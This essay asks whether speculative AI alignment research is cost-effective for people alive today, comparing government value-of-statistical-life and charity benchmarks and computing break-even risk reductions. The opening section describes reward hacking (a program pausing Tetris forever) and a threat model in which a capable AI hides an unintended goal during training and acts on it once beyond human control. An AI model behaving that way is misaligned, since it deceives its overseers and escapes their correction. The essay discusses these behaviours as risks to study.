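# Does Speculative Alignment Research Pay Off for People Alive Today?

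## What the question is and why it is asked

AI alignment is research that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. According to the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that works on alignment theory, this is difficult because trained systems can act as if they had goals, but those goals are hard to understand or control. Developers train a system by scoring its outputs and adjusting it towards higher scores, but the score only approximates what they want. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, list cases in which systems behaved in ways their developers did not intend. One program paused Tetris forever so that it could not lose. Another learned to win a video game by reaching a coin at the right-hand end of the stage. When researchers moved the coin, the program still ran to the right.

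Errors like these do little harm while people can switch a system off and retrain it. The worry is about much more capable systems. A system with a goal that nobody chose would have reason to perform well in training, hide the goal, and act on it once humans could no longer stop it. Shulman and Thornley list this kind of AI disaster with nuclear war and engineered pandemics as events that could kill billions of people.

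### Long shots within the field

Most alignment work deals with systems similar to those that companies already sell. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* estimates that more than 500 full-time staff adjust the behaviour of existing models, though this figure is rough because the reviewers spent about two hours on each line of work. Other lines of work have far fewer staff. Some of these are speculative, meaning that their own backers expect them to fail but think that success could remove much of the risk.

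One candidate for speculative alignment research is agent foundations, whose researchers look for mathematical definitions of notions such as agency and abstraction, in the hope of eventually designing systems that stay safe even when they modify themselves. A second is ARC's work on formal explanations of neural networks. ARC aims to derive what a network will do from its inner workings, instead of running it many times and counting the results. Arb Research estimated that between one and ten people work on this. A third is guaranteed-safe AI, in which researchers aim to build systems whose outputs come with a quantitative guarantee that they meet a formal safety specification.

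ARC fits the definition best because its head has published his estimate of its chances. Paul Christiano, who returned to run it in August 2026, gives it about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete. In *Returning to ARC* (Christiano, 2026), he also counts some smaller ways the work might help, and suggests that the next few years of it might cut the risk of an AI takeover from, say, 20% to 19.6%. He calls this a gamble. He is also recruiting for ARC, so these are a supporter's estimates.

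*Safeguarded AI*, a £59 million programme at ARIA, a British public agency that funds ambitious research, is a less clear-cut case. It set out in 2024 to build agreement that powerful AI should reach users only through mathematically verified "gatekeepers". Its director now thinks timely international agreement on this is less likely (Ammann 2026, *Safeguarded AI: Programme Thesis*), and the programme has turned to proof tools and cybersecurity. More secure software would help people alive today whether or not AI ever threatens their lives, so part of the case for the programme no longer depends on an unlikely outcome.

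### The dispute

Both sides argue in terms of expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. A one-in-a-thousand chance of saving five billion people has an expected value of five million lives. Shulman and Thornley illustrate such a chance with an enormous set of possible worlds. Everything we know about our own world is true in all of them, and what we don't know varies among them in proportion to the evidence. A project that cuts the risk by 0.1 percentage points prevents the catastrophe in one of every thousand worlds.

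They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people. Extinction means everybody dies and nobody comes after. If only living people count, extinction is less than twice as bad as a catastrophe that kills five of the world's eight billion or so. If future people also count, extinction may be immensely worse, because survivors of a catastrophe could rebuild. Longtermists give that difference great weight. The philosopher William MacAskill, in a reply to Scott Alexander's *“Long-Termism” vs. “Existential Risk”* (2022), defines longtermism as the view that we should do much more to protect the interests of future generations. He reserves "strong longtermism" for the view that protecting those interests should be the key moral priority of our time.

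Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who popularised the idea of existential risk, has estimated that the future might hold 10^52 human lives, if people settle other star systems and learn to run human minds on computers. Almost any probability multiplied by a number that large outweighs every other consideration. The journalist Dylan Matthews objected to this reasoning in a 2015 critique, which *Stop Adding Zeroes* (Alexander, 2015) quotes at length. A $1,000 gift to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an early AI safety organisation, might lower the chance of disaster by 10^-17, which would save more lives in expectation than have ever existed, or by something like 10^-66, which would make the gift worthless. Matthews saw no way of telling which, and concluded that the argument could not guide anyone.

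Critics often call this kind of reasoning a Pascal's mugging, after a thought experiment in which a stranger asks for your wallet and promises a reward so large that even a tiny chance he is honest seems to justify handing it over. Philosophers use "fanaticism" for the willingness to let tiny chances of huge payoffs outweigh any sure good. In *Pascal's Mugging and AI Safety*, the programmer Bram Cohen accuses safety institutes of Pascal's mugging. He says that the premises of AI doom are speculation and that institutes which study safety without building AI have achieved next to nothing.

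Alexander replied to Matthews that 10^-66 is not a believable probability for anything a donor might do. He reached a similar figure by multiplying the chances of several unlikely events: a man wins the lottery twice in a row, a presidential election is tied, and the man is then caught by a tornado, struck by a meteorite and blown up by terrorists at about the same time. He added that people who worry about AI seldom use the astronomical argument and do not depend on it.

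This rules out the most implausible number, but it doesn't show that the research is worth funding for the sake of people alive today. At 10^-17, the probability Matthews treated as favourable, the $1,000 saves less than a ten-millionth of a life in expectation if we count only the eight billion people now alive. If the true probabilities are anywhere near that low, the critics are right that only the astronomical value of all the future lives that extinction would prevent could justify the money.

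Defenders think the probabilities are many orders of magnitude higher and the danger is close. In a later essay, Alexander tells readers under about fifty that AI might kill them and everyone they know, which matters even to people who don't care about the year 30,000. Shulman and Thornley want an argument of this kind for a political reason. They point out that the longtermist case would justify extreme sacrifices by living people for tiny reductions in risk, and voters would not accept those sacrifices. A democratic government therefore needs a case that its present citizens could accept for their own sake.

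The effects on people alive today also matter to some people who care about the far future. *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI* describes the replacement of humanity by AI systems as an absolute disaster for the eight billion people alive, but not an astronomical one, because the loss would be limited to them. On that view, the deaths of living people are most of what is at stake in an AI takeover.

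### Who belongs to the present generation

The phrase "the present generation" can mean a government's own living citizens, everyone alive now, or everyone alive when the catastrophe strikes, and the calculation gives a different result for each.

Governments mostly consider their own citizens. The United States has about 330 million people, some 4% of the world's population, so an official who leaves out foreigners leaves out about 96% of the people at risk. Shulman and Thornley also distinguish Americans who are already alive from all the Americans a catastrophe would kill. They calculate that preventing a catastrophe in 2035 would save American life-years, about 80% of which would go to people alive in 2025.

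Whether to include that fifth is a moral choice. Someone who holds a person-affecting view, on which an outcome is better or worse only through its effects on particular people, may want to count only people who already exist. But a child born in 2028 who dies in 2035 is a victim in the ordinary sense, and one can mourn her without being a longtermist. The choice changes the total modestly for a catastrophe ten years off but greatly for one late in the century, because most of the victims then would be people who do not exist yet.

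In the strict sense, present-generation stakes are only the lives and life-years of people alive now. This is a demanding test, because a project that saves enough of those lives to justify its cost would still be justified if children born later were also counted, but the reverse may not hold. Counting only a country's own citizens is narrower still, but it does not always make the test harder, because governments pay far more to save a life than charities do.

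### The field and the single programme

People often confuse the question of whether reducing AI risk as a whole is worthwhile with the question of whether to fund one research programme that will probably fail. A high risk of catastrophe helps answer the first question, but it helps much less with the second, because a programme's value depends on the chance that it makes a difference. Similarly, the fact that cancer kills a great many people is not enough reason to put a particular compound into trials. In Christiano's example, the risk of takeover is 20% and ARC accounts for a reduction of 0.4 percentage points, so an assessment of ARC should count only the 0.4 points.

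Readers can make the same mistake with published cost-benefit results. Shulman and Thornley assess a package of measures against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters, projected to cost less than $400 billion over ten years. Up to $10 billion would go to AI safety and governance, and most of the rest to biological defences. The package could pass a cost-benefit test even if the AI portion achieved nothing, so a funder could infer little from a pass about alignment research in general, and even less about agent foundations.

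A field can have a good chance of success even if each programme in it will probably fail. If ten programmes each had an independent 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeded would be about 65%. Christiano defends ARC partly on these grounds, arguing that if every safety project with similar resources were as promising, some of them would succeed. But independence is an optimistic assumption. Christiano himself thinks the mainstream approaches may all fail together, and so could speculative programmes that share a mistaken picture of future AI. A programme can also add to the danger, for instance by helping developers build more capable systems sooner, and any estimate of the field's value should subtract that harm.

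### The steps of the test

The core of the calculation is one line:

expected lives saved = people counted × share of them the catastrophe would kill × fall in the probability of the catastrophe

Dividing the programme's cost by the result gives a price per life. To calculate and judge this price, an assessor has to settle five questions.

1. Whose lives count: a country's own citizens, everyone alive now, or everyone alive at the time.
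2. Which bar the price must clear. A project passes the government bar if it costs less than the expected number of citizens saved times the value of a statistical life, which is what a group pays for small cuts in risk that together prevent one expected death. It passes the charity bar if it saves a life anywhere for less than the best global health charities do.
3. How much risk the programme removes. This depends on its chance of success, on how much a success would help, and on whether someone else would have found the same thing in time anyway.
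4. When the benefit arrives. Research that finishes after dangerous systems appear saves nobody, and by the time of a late catastrophe many people now alive will have died of other causes. Advanced AI might also save lives, so any delay to it has a price.
5. What the work costs, including the other uses of the money and of the researchers' time.

The answer can depend on both a programme's cost and the bar used to judge it. Alexander reckons in a 2022 essay that a one-in-a-million chance of preventing an apocalypse is worth 7,000 lives, which charities of the kind recommended by the evaluator GiveWell could save for $30 million. A programme that bought the same chance for $20 million would pass the charity bar, and one that needed $300 million would fail it. Yet the $300 million programme could easily pass the American government bar. A one-in-a-million chance of saving 330 million Americans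 equals 330 expected lives. US agencies value preventing one death at roughly $12 million, so those lives are worth about $4 billion before any adjustment for timing. Alexander doubts that anyone can reliably calculate chances as small as one in a million, and he expects that $30 million could buy a much better one.

If the benefits to people alive today are enough to justify a programme, its defenders can leave future generations out of the argument, although some other project might still save more lives for the same money. If they are not enough, the programme may still deserve support, but the case for it has to depend on benefits to people who do not yet exist, and its defenders need a better reply to Matthews.

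## What governments and charities pay to save a life

### How economists arrive at a value per life

How much a government will spend to save a life depends on the value of a statistical life (VSL). Many people wrongly take this term to mean that an agency would pay millions of dollars to save a named person.

Suppose 10,000 people each face a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying from some hazard this year, and each would pay $1,420 to eliminate that risk. On average, the hazard would kill one of them. Together they would pay $14.2 million to prevent that one death, so their value of a statistical life (VSL) is $14.2 million. *Valuing reductions in the risk of death in benefit–cost analyses* gives the general rule, which is to divide the amount a person will pay by the change in risk.

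Economists infer these payments from wages or ask about them in surveys. If two jobs are alike except that one carries an extra 1-in-10,000 risk of death each year and pays $1,420 more, people who take the riskier job are trading money for risk at the same rate as in the example. Real jobs differ in many other ways, so researchers have to separate the premium for danger from those for skill or unpleasant hours. They also can't use wages to measure how children or retired people value risk.

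Surveys can cover people who have no wage, but the answers may be unreliable. The economist James Hammitt cites a suggestion that many respondents don't really weigh the size of the risk, which is hard to do, and instead name a sum that wouldn't upset their household budget (Hammitt (2020), *Valuing mortality risk in the time of COVID-19*).

Some analysts use a different measure, which counts only the production the economy loses when someone dies. It leaves out everything else people value about being alive, and it would put the value of a pensioner's life close to zero.

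*Welfare Costs of Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2020) reports that estimates of the value of a statistical life (VSL) range from 3 to 10 times a person's lifetime income or consumption, with an average of about 7. Among the American studies it cites, one based on airbags and used-car prices gives $9 million to $11 million, and one based on soldiers' decisions to re-enlist gives only $3 million to $4 million, perhaps because soldiers mind danger less than other people do. This fourfold difference is small compared with the factor of 10^49 between Matthews's two guesses about what alignment research can achieve.

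### Current government practice

The American figure used here comes from the US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021). In its table of current values, in effect since March 2026, the department sets the VSL at $14.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2025. The 2012 figure was $9.1 million, and the department has since raised it for inflation and real income growth without changing the method it adopted in 2013.

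American agencies generally assign the same value to everyone's life. In 2024, however, the Consumer Product Safety Commission issued guidance that would have valued people under 18 at twice the adult figure, about $26 million each, in some of its calculations. It withdrew the guidance in a notice in the Federal Register (2026), saying that the evidence was thin and that a child's value would halve at 18. Agencies have also avoided assigning lower values to older people since 2003, when the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) did so for people over 65 and drew an outcry.

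A single value of a statistical life (VSL) is convenient for a catastrophe that would kill people of every age, but researchers disagree about how much the value falls with age. In most of the theoretical models that Hammitt reviews, the VSL at age 40 is at least three times the VSL at age 75. Surveys suggest a much smaller gap, and about half of those in one review found no decline with age.

The values also differ between countries. British official appraisals value preventing a death at roughly £2 million, about a fifth of the American figure. Richer people pay more to avoid risk, but British incomes are well over half of American ones, so income cannot explain most of the gap. Much of it must come from how each government chose its number. Analysts can add up deaths across countries using each country's own value, as *The global COVID-19 mortality cost report card* does, but an American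 death then counts several times as much as a death in a poor country.

#### Discounting and whose benefits count

A benefit counts for less the later it arrives. The main American rules for this discounting are in Circular A-4, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) guidance to agencies on analysing regulations. The 2003 version uses discount rates of 3% a year, which approximates how people trade consumption now against consumption later, and 7% a year, which approximates the pre-tax return on private investment.

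The Biden administration replaced that version in November 2023 and cut the main rate to 2%. On 31 January 2025, President Trump ordered OMB to bring back the 2003 text (Federal Register, *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation* (2025)).

The choice of rate matters more the later the catastrophe would come:

| Years until the death would have occurred | Value today of $1 of benefit at 2% | At 3% | At 7% |
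|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $0.82 | $0.74 | $0.51 |
| 30 | $0.55 | $0.41 | $0.13 |

If incomes keep growing, the value of a statistical life (VSL) will be higher when the catastrophe comes, which partly offsets the discounting. Anyone discounting a future death should therefore start from the future VSL, in constant prices, rather than today's.

Circular A-4 covers regulation, but a grant for alignment research is public spending. Circular A-94 covers federal investments, and OMB publishes new discount rates under it every year. However, OMB (2026) says these rates are for decisions such as whether to lease or buy a building, and do not apply to benefit-cost analysis of public investment. An assessor of a research programme can reasonably use the 3% and 7% rates and show both results.

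The same reversal affected whose lives count, because the withdrawn changes to the circular included counting the worldwide effects of climate change as benefits (The Regulatory Review, *Another Blow to Regulatory Benefit-Cost Analysis*, 2025). The economist Kip Viscusi, who reviewed the draft for OMB, had objected that agencies should always report benefits to the United States and treat these as the main result (Viscusi, *Viscusi Circular A-4 Peer Review Comments and Guidance for Future Revisions*). For global problems, he would also report global benefits. He would count what Americans gain when other countries reciprocate, and what they would give up out of concern for foreigners. A government bar that counts only Americans is therefore close to ordinary practice, though a little strict.

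#### How far agencies follow the method

The government bar is based on a method that economists recommend and that agencies have used for decades, but the US government does not always follow it. Robinson (2025) complains in *Guidance Is Not Enough* that the analyses of many major regulations lack reasonably complete estimates of benefits and costs, and that some have no numerical estimate of benefits at all.

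The current administration has moved further from the method. In January 2026 the EPA stopped putting a dollar value on the health benefits of reducing fine particles and ozone, saying its earlier practice had given the public "false precision and confidence" (Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program, *EPA Ceased Monetization of Public Health Benefits in Air Regulations* (2026)). In comments carried by Newsday, Viscusi called a value of zero for expected lives saved "unprecedented". Resources for the Future's *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits* rebuts the agency's reasons point by point. Fraas, Lutter and Viscusi (2026) add in *Another Trump Turn from Reaganism* that the administration has told agencies to decide which rules to repeal by whether a statute requires them, regardless of their costs and benefits.

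Meeting the government's threshold for cost per life saved does not entitle a project to funding. But if the government would spend $14.2 million to prevent an expected death on the roads, its officials need a reason to refuse a cheaper way to prevent an expected death from AI.

### The charity bar

A donor who wants to save lives can do it for far less than $14.2 million. GiveWell (2021) explains its estimates on a page that it last updated in November 2025. The figures are averages for grants from 2022 to 2024, rounded up to the nearest $500:

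| Programme | Cost per unit delivered | Cost per life saved |
|---|---|---|
| Vitamin A supplements | $2 per child per year | $3,500 |
| Malaria medicine | $7 per child treated | $4,000 |
| Cash incentives for vaccination | $146 per extra infant vaccinated | $4,500 |
| Malaria nets | $6 per net | $5,500 |

At these prices, a donor pays for about 570 courses of malaria medicine for each death prevented, because most of the children treated would have lived anyway.

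GiveWell's total spending gives a rough check on the cost of saving a life. According to its *Metrics Report 2025*, GiveWell directed $427 million to programmes in the year to January 2026 and expects them to save about 86,000 lives, at just under $5,000 each. The true cost per life was somewhat lower, because the $427 million includes grants for other purposes, such as raising incomes, and the 86,000 excludes any lives those grants save. A round $5,000 per life is a fair benchmark for charities.

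This figure is an average, and the cost varies from place to place. In March 2024 GiveWell made one grant for malaria medicine in Borno, Nigeria, at about $3,500 per life saved and another in Togo at $6,500. A donor with more money has to move on to the costlier places, so GiveWell expects its future grants to become less cost-effective.

The two bars also measure different things, since a VSL is what a life-saving intervention is worth to the people it protects, while GiveWell's figure is what it costs to save a life.

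### Break-even probabilities

With a value per life, an assessor can turn the question round. Instead of guessing how much a project cuts the risk and then judging the price, she can work out how large the cut would have to be. The break-even probability is

p = cost / (people counted × value per life)

Here p is how much the project reduces the probability of extinction, not the project's chance of success. In Christiano's example, p is 0.4 percentage points.

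For the government bar, take 340 million Americans at $14.2 million each, which comes to about $4.8 quadrillion. For the charity bar, take 8.2 billion people at $5,000 each, which comes to $41 trillion. Without discounting, the results are:

| Cost of the project | Break-even probability, government bar | Break-even probability, charity bar |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 1 in 480 million | 1 in 4.1 million |
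| $100 million | 1 in 48 million | 1 in 410,000 |
| $1 billion | 1 in 4.8 million | 1 in 41,000 |
| Cost per percentage point | $48 trillion | $410 billion |

The last row gives the most a funder could pay for each percentage point of risk removed and still break even.

The charity threshold is about 120 times harder to meet than the American one. It covers 24 times as many people, but at about 1/2,800 of the American value per life.

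Discounting raises the break-even probability, though not by much. If the deaths are ten years away, a $10 million project breaks even on the government bar at about 1 in 360 million at a 3% rate and 1 in 245 million at 7%. If they are thirty years away, the 7% rate gives 1 in 63 million. The lower British valuation and smaller population matter more. A £10 million grant judged only by its benefits to Britain's roughly 69 million people would need to cut the risk by about 1 in 14 million to break even.

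The formula assumes that the catastrophe kills everyone counted. One that killed five billion of the 8.2 billion people would raise the charity figures by about 60%, so a $10 million project would need a 1 in 2.5 million chance of preventing it.

The $1,000 gift in Matthews's example meets the charity bar if it cuts the risk of extinction by about 1 in 41 billion. That reduction is more than two million times larger than his favourable figure of 10^-17. At 10^-17, the gift would also miss the government bar by a factor of about 20,000.

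Whether $1 billion of real alignment work would cut the risk of extinction by 1 in 41,000 depends on the research and can't be calculated from the formula. But a critic who accepts the government bar has to argue that it would cut the risk by less than 1 in 4.8 million, which is a strong claim about a field that is still young and small. The claim would be easier to defend if the research might also do harm, because the net effect could then be zero or negative. In that case, the project would not be worth funding however highly lives were valued.

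Both prices hold only for small amounts of spending. At the charity price of $5,000 a life, $410 billion would save 82 million people. But according to figures that GiveWell quotes, about 4.3 million children under five die each year in low-income and lower-middle-income countries, so donors would have to prevent every one of those deaths for 19 years. They would run out of opportunities to save a life for $5,000 long before that. A few million dollars could save lives at that price, but hundreds of billions would save fewer lives per dollar, so $410 billion understates what a percentage point would be worth to a donor who wants to save lives.

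### Whether a VSL can be used for extinction

The government bar has the same problem, but worse. The VSL of all Americans together is about 160 times the country's annual output of roughly $30 trillion, so nobody could pay it. Martin and Pindyck similarly point out that applying the VSL to a country's whole population can easily give a total that exceeds the present value of everything the country will produce in the next 40 years.

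The VSL is the rate at which people trade money for small reductions in their risk of death. An American's VSL of $14.2 million implies that he would pay about $1,420 to reduce that risk by 1 in 10,000. It was never meant to be a sum he could hand over, since $14.2 million is about 160 years of average output per person. The VSL therefore can't be the price of the whole loss in a catastrophe. Some people conclude that it is meaningless for catastrophes, but it can still be used to value small reductions in the risk of one.

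An alignment project would offer Americans only a small cut in their risk of dying. If it lowered the probability of extinction by 0.01 percentage points, each person's chance of dying in the catastrophe would fall by 1 in 10,000. At the official value of a statistical life (VSL), that is worth $1,420 a person, or about $480 billion for the country, which is 1.6% of a year's output. People could pay this, and economists often use risks of this size to explain the VSL.

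#### When the rate stops working

Hammitt's paper shows how quickly this rate falls as the reduction in risk grows. His example is a person who has $60,000 to spend and is initially willing to pay at a rate of $10 million per statistical life. Each payment leaves her poorer, so she offers less for the next reduction in risk. She is also more likely to survive and need her remaining money, so she is less willing to spend it.

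How fast the rate falls depends mostly on the elasticity of the VSL, meaning the percentage by which it falls when wealth falls by 1%. With an elasticity of one, the wealth she has left after paying for a cut of size δ is

w(δ) = w₀ / (1 + δ/s₀)^(s₀V₀/w₀)

where w₀ is her starting wealth, s₀ is her chance of surviving the year without the cut, and V₀ is her starting VSL. What she would pay is w₀ minus w(δ). Hammitt puts her risk of dying that year at 1% and calculates her payments for several elasticities:

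| Cut in the risk of dying this year | Payment if the VSL stayed fixed | Elasticity of 1 | Elasticity of 3 | Elasticity of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | $1,000 | $992 | $976 | $925 |
| 1 in 1,000 | $10,000 | $9,210 | $8,040 | $5,810 |
| 1 in 100 | $100,000 | $48,600 | $31,100 | $15,900 |

For a 1 in 10,000 cut in risk, the simple multiplication is at most 8% too high, even with an elasticity far above any that researchers have found. For a 1 in 100 cut, it is at least double what it should be. Hammitt doubts even the lower figures for a cut that large. He finds it implausible that a household living on $60,000 would spend $48,000 to remove a 1% risk, since it would have to give up most of its spending on housing, transport and food. One explanation he considers is that people set aside a fixed share of their budget for safety and will not exceed it. If that share were 20%, the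 VSL would respond to spending five times as strongly as the usual estimates imply.

Analysts of COVID-19 had to value far larger changes in risk than those in ordinary regulation. The model in *Physical distancing versus testing with self-isolation for controlling an emerging epidemic* includes changes of nearly 1 in 100 in the annual risk of death, so it uses a VSL adjusted downwards.

Because extinction would kill everyone in a household, a household of four would be buying protection for all four members out of one budget, unlike Hammitt's single buyer. At the official rate, cutting the risk by 0.01 percentage points would cost the household $5,680, which is a lot but possible, especially if spread over several years. A cut of 0.1 points would cost $56,800, nearly all of the $60,000 in Hammitt's example. The VSL is therefore safe to use for cuts of up to about 0.01 points, but it becomes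 too high well before 0.1. The table's $48 trillion per percentage point is only a rate for comparing small projects, because no country would pay 160% of its annual output for a whole point.

Most real proposals cost far too little to strain household budgets. A $1 billion programme costs each American about $3, and to break even it needs to cut the risk by 1 in 4.8 million. A possible weakness at this scale is that nobody has good evidence of how people value a risk that small. In theory the rate should hold, but people can hardly tell a 1-in-5-million risk from a 1-in-50-million one. An agency has to assume that they would want it to value both at the rate they show for larger risks.

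#### People already in great danger

A person who already faces a high risk of death has reason to pay more for each unit of safety. Economists call this the dead-anyway effect: money is of little use to someone who will probably not live to spend it. Martin and Pindyck give the standard formula for the VSL, in which p is now the person's existing risk of death:

VSL = [u(w) − v(w)] / [(1 − p)u′(w) + p v′(w)]

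The numerator is how much better it is to be alive with wealth w than to die and leave it behind. The denominator is the value of one more dollar, averaged over living and dying. The term v′(w) is the value of an extra dollar after its owner's death, mainly to heirs. As p rises, this average falls, so the VSL rises.

Hammitt assumes that a dollar has no value after death, which gives the largest possible effect. This is an exaggeration for an ordinary death, because people care about their children, but it is about right for extinction, which would leave no heirs. The VSL then rises in proportion to 1/(1 − p), where p is the existing risk of extinction. A 20% risk raises the VSL by a quarter, and a 50% risk doubles it. Americans who thought the risk was 50% would therefore be willing to pay up to about $28 million per statistical life for a small reduction, and the break-even probabilities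 would be half those in the table. No risk estimate in the usual range would change the result by a factor of ten.

People still can't pay more than they own. In Hammitt's calculations, someone with a 50% chance of dying would pay $1,950 to reduce that risk by 1 in 10,000, about twice as much as someone in little danger would pay for the same reduction. To reduce it by 10 percentage points, the same person would pay practically all of their $60,000, which is only $600,000 per statistical life.

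Martin and Pindyck say that a person might pay much more than the VSL to avoid certain death, but they also cite a study by Hugonnier and colleagues that estimates a VSL of $8.4 million and finds that people would pay only $447,000 to escape certain death. The low figure reflects how much money people can raise, however much they want to live, which helps reconcile the two remarks. A rich person might well pay more than their own VSL, but most people don't have the money.

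A loss can be larger than the most anyone could pay to avoid it, and Martin and Pindyck's own model shows why the difference matters. They study pandemics that kill a random part of the population, and express each death as an equivalent fall in a living person's consumption. With a VSL of seven times lifetime consumption and moderate risk aversion, a death counts the same as an 88% fall. This is sensible enough for a disease that kills one person in twenty, which in the model is equivalent to a 26% fall in everybody's consumption. But for a disease that kills everybody, it makes extinction no worse than everyone surviving on 12% of what they consume now, which in America would be about $5,000 a year each. Hundreds of millions of people live on less than that, and few of them would prefer human extinction. So the VSL times the population is more than Americans could ever pay to avoid extinction,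 and may still be less than the loss is worth to them.

Martin and Pindyck defend their use of the value of a statistical life (VSL) on the grounds that even a severe pandemic gives each person only a small chance of dying. Some estimates of the risk from AI are high, so that defense does not always apply to alignment research. But one can still argue that each project changes the risk only slightly. In that case the standard VSL is, if anything, too low, because people who already face a high risk of death will pay more to reduce it (the dead-anyway effect).

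#### Dread and competing catastrophes

People may also care about how they would die. Hammitt thinks a larger VSL is plausible for risks that are dreaded, unfamiliar, catastrophic or hard to estimate, and AI risk is all of these. But he finds the evidence on the size of the adjustment weak, so it is safer to use the official figure unadjusted. No VSL study was designed to settle whether it matters that these deaths would all happen together or not at all, which is a question about attitudes to risk.

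A government also faces more than one possible catastrophe. Martin and Pindyck estimate that people would permanently give up more than 10% of their consumption to be free of major pandemics, but they show that such amounts do not simply add up. In their model, people who would give up 10% to avert pandemics alone and 10% to avert economic disasters alone would give up less than 19% to avert both. Yet each threat also makes people willing to pay more to remove the other. An agency deciding whether to spend $3 a head on alignment research can ignore these interactions, but one planning to spend several percent of national income on AI, pandemics and nuclear war has to value the whole plan at once, since the same households would pay for all of it.

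## Government cost-benefit analyses of preventing catastrophes

Several analysts have multiplied the value of a life by the chance of a catastrophe to work out how much to spend on preventing it. The earlier ones wrote about asteroids and engineered diseases and mostly counted future generations, so their results need reworking before they apply to people alive today.

### Early estimates for asteroids and pandemics

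*The Case of the Menacing Asteroid*, published in Resources, reports that Richard Posner, an American judge who wrote widely on law and economics, argued in his 2004 book *Catastrophe* that spending on preventing a disaster should equal its cost times its probability. It also reports that he thought the United States spent too little on detecting asteroids, at about $4 million a year. But cost times probability is the expected loss, which is the most that complete protection could be worth. A project that removes a tenth of the risk is worth a tenth as much.

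The answer also depends on whose lives are counted. RealClearScience's *How Much Should We Spend to Avert Our Own Extinction?* (2020) reports a calculation that values every present and future life at $50,000. This puts the cost of extinction at $150 quintillion and would justify spending up to $750 trillion a year on asteroid defence, more than nine times the world's annual output. Those figures imply a yearly risk of 1 in 200,000. At the same risk and value per life, the limit falls to about $2 billion a year if only the 7.8 billion people alive in 2020 are counted.

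Matheny (2007), in *Reducing the Risk of Human Extinction*, also counted all future lives. The Lifeboat Foundation, which he advised, gives his estimate for asteroid defence as about $2.50 per life-year saved. He also estimated that even if humanity would die out within a generation anyway, ordinary values of a statistical life would justify spending $16 billion to $32 billion a year, or roughly $2 to $5 for each person then alive. The actual cost seems much lower. AI Impacts' *Costs of extinction risk mitigation* cites a 2010 estimate of $250 million a year for tracking 90% of the near-Earth objects at least 140 metres across and testing a way to deflect one. So asteroid defence can be justified without counting future generations, at least if Matheny was right to assume that it would work half the time.

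The risk from engineered pandemics is harder to estimate because there is no record of past ones. Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017), in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, used three rough methods. First, they cited an informal survey at a 2008 conference, where the median participant gave a 2% chance that an engineered pandemic would cause extinction by 2100 and a 0.05% chance that a natural one would. Second, they took estimates of how often research on dangerous pathogens might start a pandemic and assumed that one in 10,000 such pandemics would lead to extinction. Third, they extrapolated from the death tolls of past attacks and wars, in which a few events account for most of the deaths.

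Their published costs count 10^16 future life-years. Seven billion people with 50 years left to live have only 350 billion life-years between them, so counting only those people makes each cost about 28,600 times higher:

| Method | Risk of extinction | Published cost per life-year | Cost counting 7 billion people for 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey | 0.05% to 2% by 2100 | $0.125 to $5 | $3,600 to $140,000 |
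| Pathogen research | 0.016 to 0.8 in a million per year | $31 to $1,600 | $890,000 to $46 million |
| Past attacks and wars | 0.5 to 1.4 in a million per year | $18 to $50 | $510,000 to $1.4 million |

For comparison, a VSL of $14.2 million spread over 40 remaining years is about $355,000 a year. Only the survey gives costs per life-year below that. If the United States paid for everything and counted only its own citizens, the costs would be another 24 times higher, and only the 2% estimate would stay below $355,000, at about $86,000 per life-year. Millett and Snyder-Beattie themselves call the survey answers subjective and probably unreliable.

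The last column leaves out the smaller pandemics that the same spending would prevent, and the costs assume that safety is expensive, with $250 billion buying a 1% relative cut in a century's risk. Even so, spending that looks overwhelmingly worthwhile at $5 per life-year can fail a cost-benefit test when future people aren't counted.

### Shulman and Thornley's calculation

Shulman and Thornley avoid this problem by leaving future generations out of their analysis. They take their risk estimates mainly from the philosopher Toby Ord, who puts the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next century at 10% from AI and 3% from engineered pandemics, and the chance of a full-scale nuclear war at 5%. If these risks are independent, the chance of at least one such disaster is about 17% over the century, or 1.85% a decade if spread evenly. An average American's chance of dying in one of them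 within ten years is then about 1%, ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

Spreading the risk evenly over time is only a convenience. Ord's 10% for AI combines a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2120 with a 20% chance of catastrophe if it arrives. Shulman and Thornley expected human-level AI sooner, closer to the date in a survey of machine-learning researchers, which put the chance at 50% by 2059. An earlier arrival would put more of the danger in the next few decades, though they accepted that the worst of it might still be more than ten years away.

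Their package would cost $319.6 billion over a decade, which they round up to $400 billion:

| Measure | Cost over ten years |
|---|---|
| Pandemic preparedness, from President Biden's 2023 budget request | $176.4 billion |
| A network to monitor water for new pathogens | $122.4 billion |
| Staff and budget for the Biological Weapons Convention | $0.8 billion |
| Reducing the risk of nuclear war | up to $10 billion |
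| AI safety and governance | up to $10 billion |

About 94% of the money goes to biological defences. They then assume that the whole package cuts the risk of a global catastrophe this decade by 0.1 percentage points, and work out what that is worth to Americans:

| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Cut in the risk of a catastrophe | 0.1 points |
| An American's chance of dying in one (5 billion deaths among at most 9 billion people) | 5/9 |
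| Cut in each American's risk of death | 0.055 points |
| Expected lives saved among 330 million Americans | 181,500 |
| Value at $7 million per life | $1.27 trillion |
| Value today, with ten years' discounting at 7% | $646 billion |
| Part that goes to Americans already alive (80%) | $517 billion |

The benefits are about 1.6 times the cost, or 1.3 times if only Americans already alive count. The second ratio assumes they receive 80% of the benefits, which is cautious because 80% is their share of the *life-years* saved, while the calculation gives every *life* the same value. Counting by lives would raise their share to roughly 90%, since babies born over the decade will make up about a tenth of the 2035 population.

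The $646 billion figure does not depend on the 1.85% risk estimate, provided the package still removes 0.1 percentage points. The estimate does help to check whether the assumed cut is believable. A cut of 0.1 points is about a twentieth of the decade's risk, which sounds modest for $400 billion of spending.

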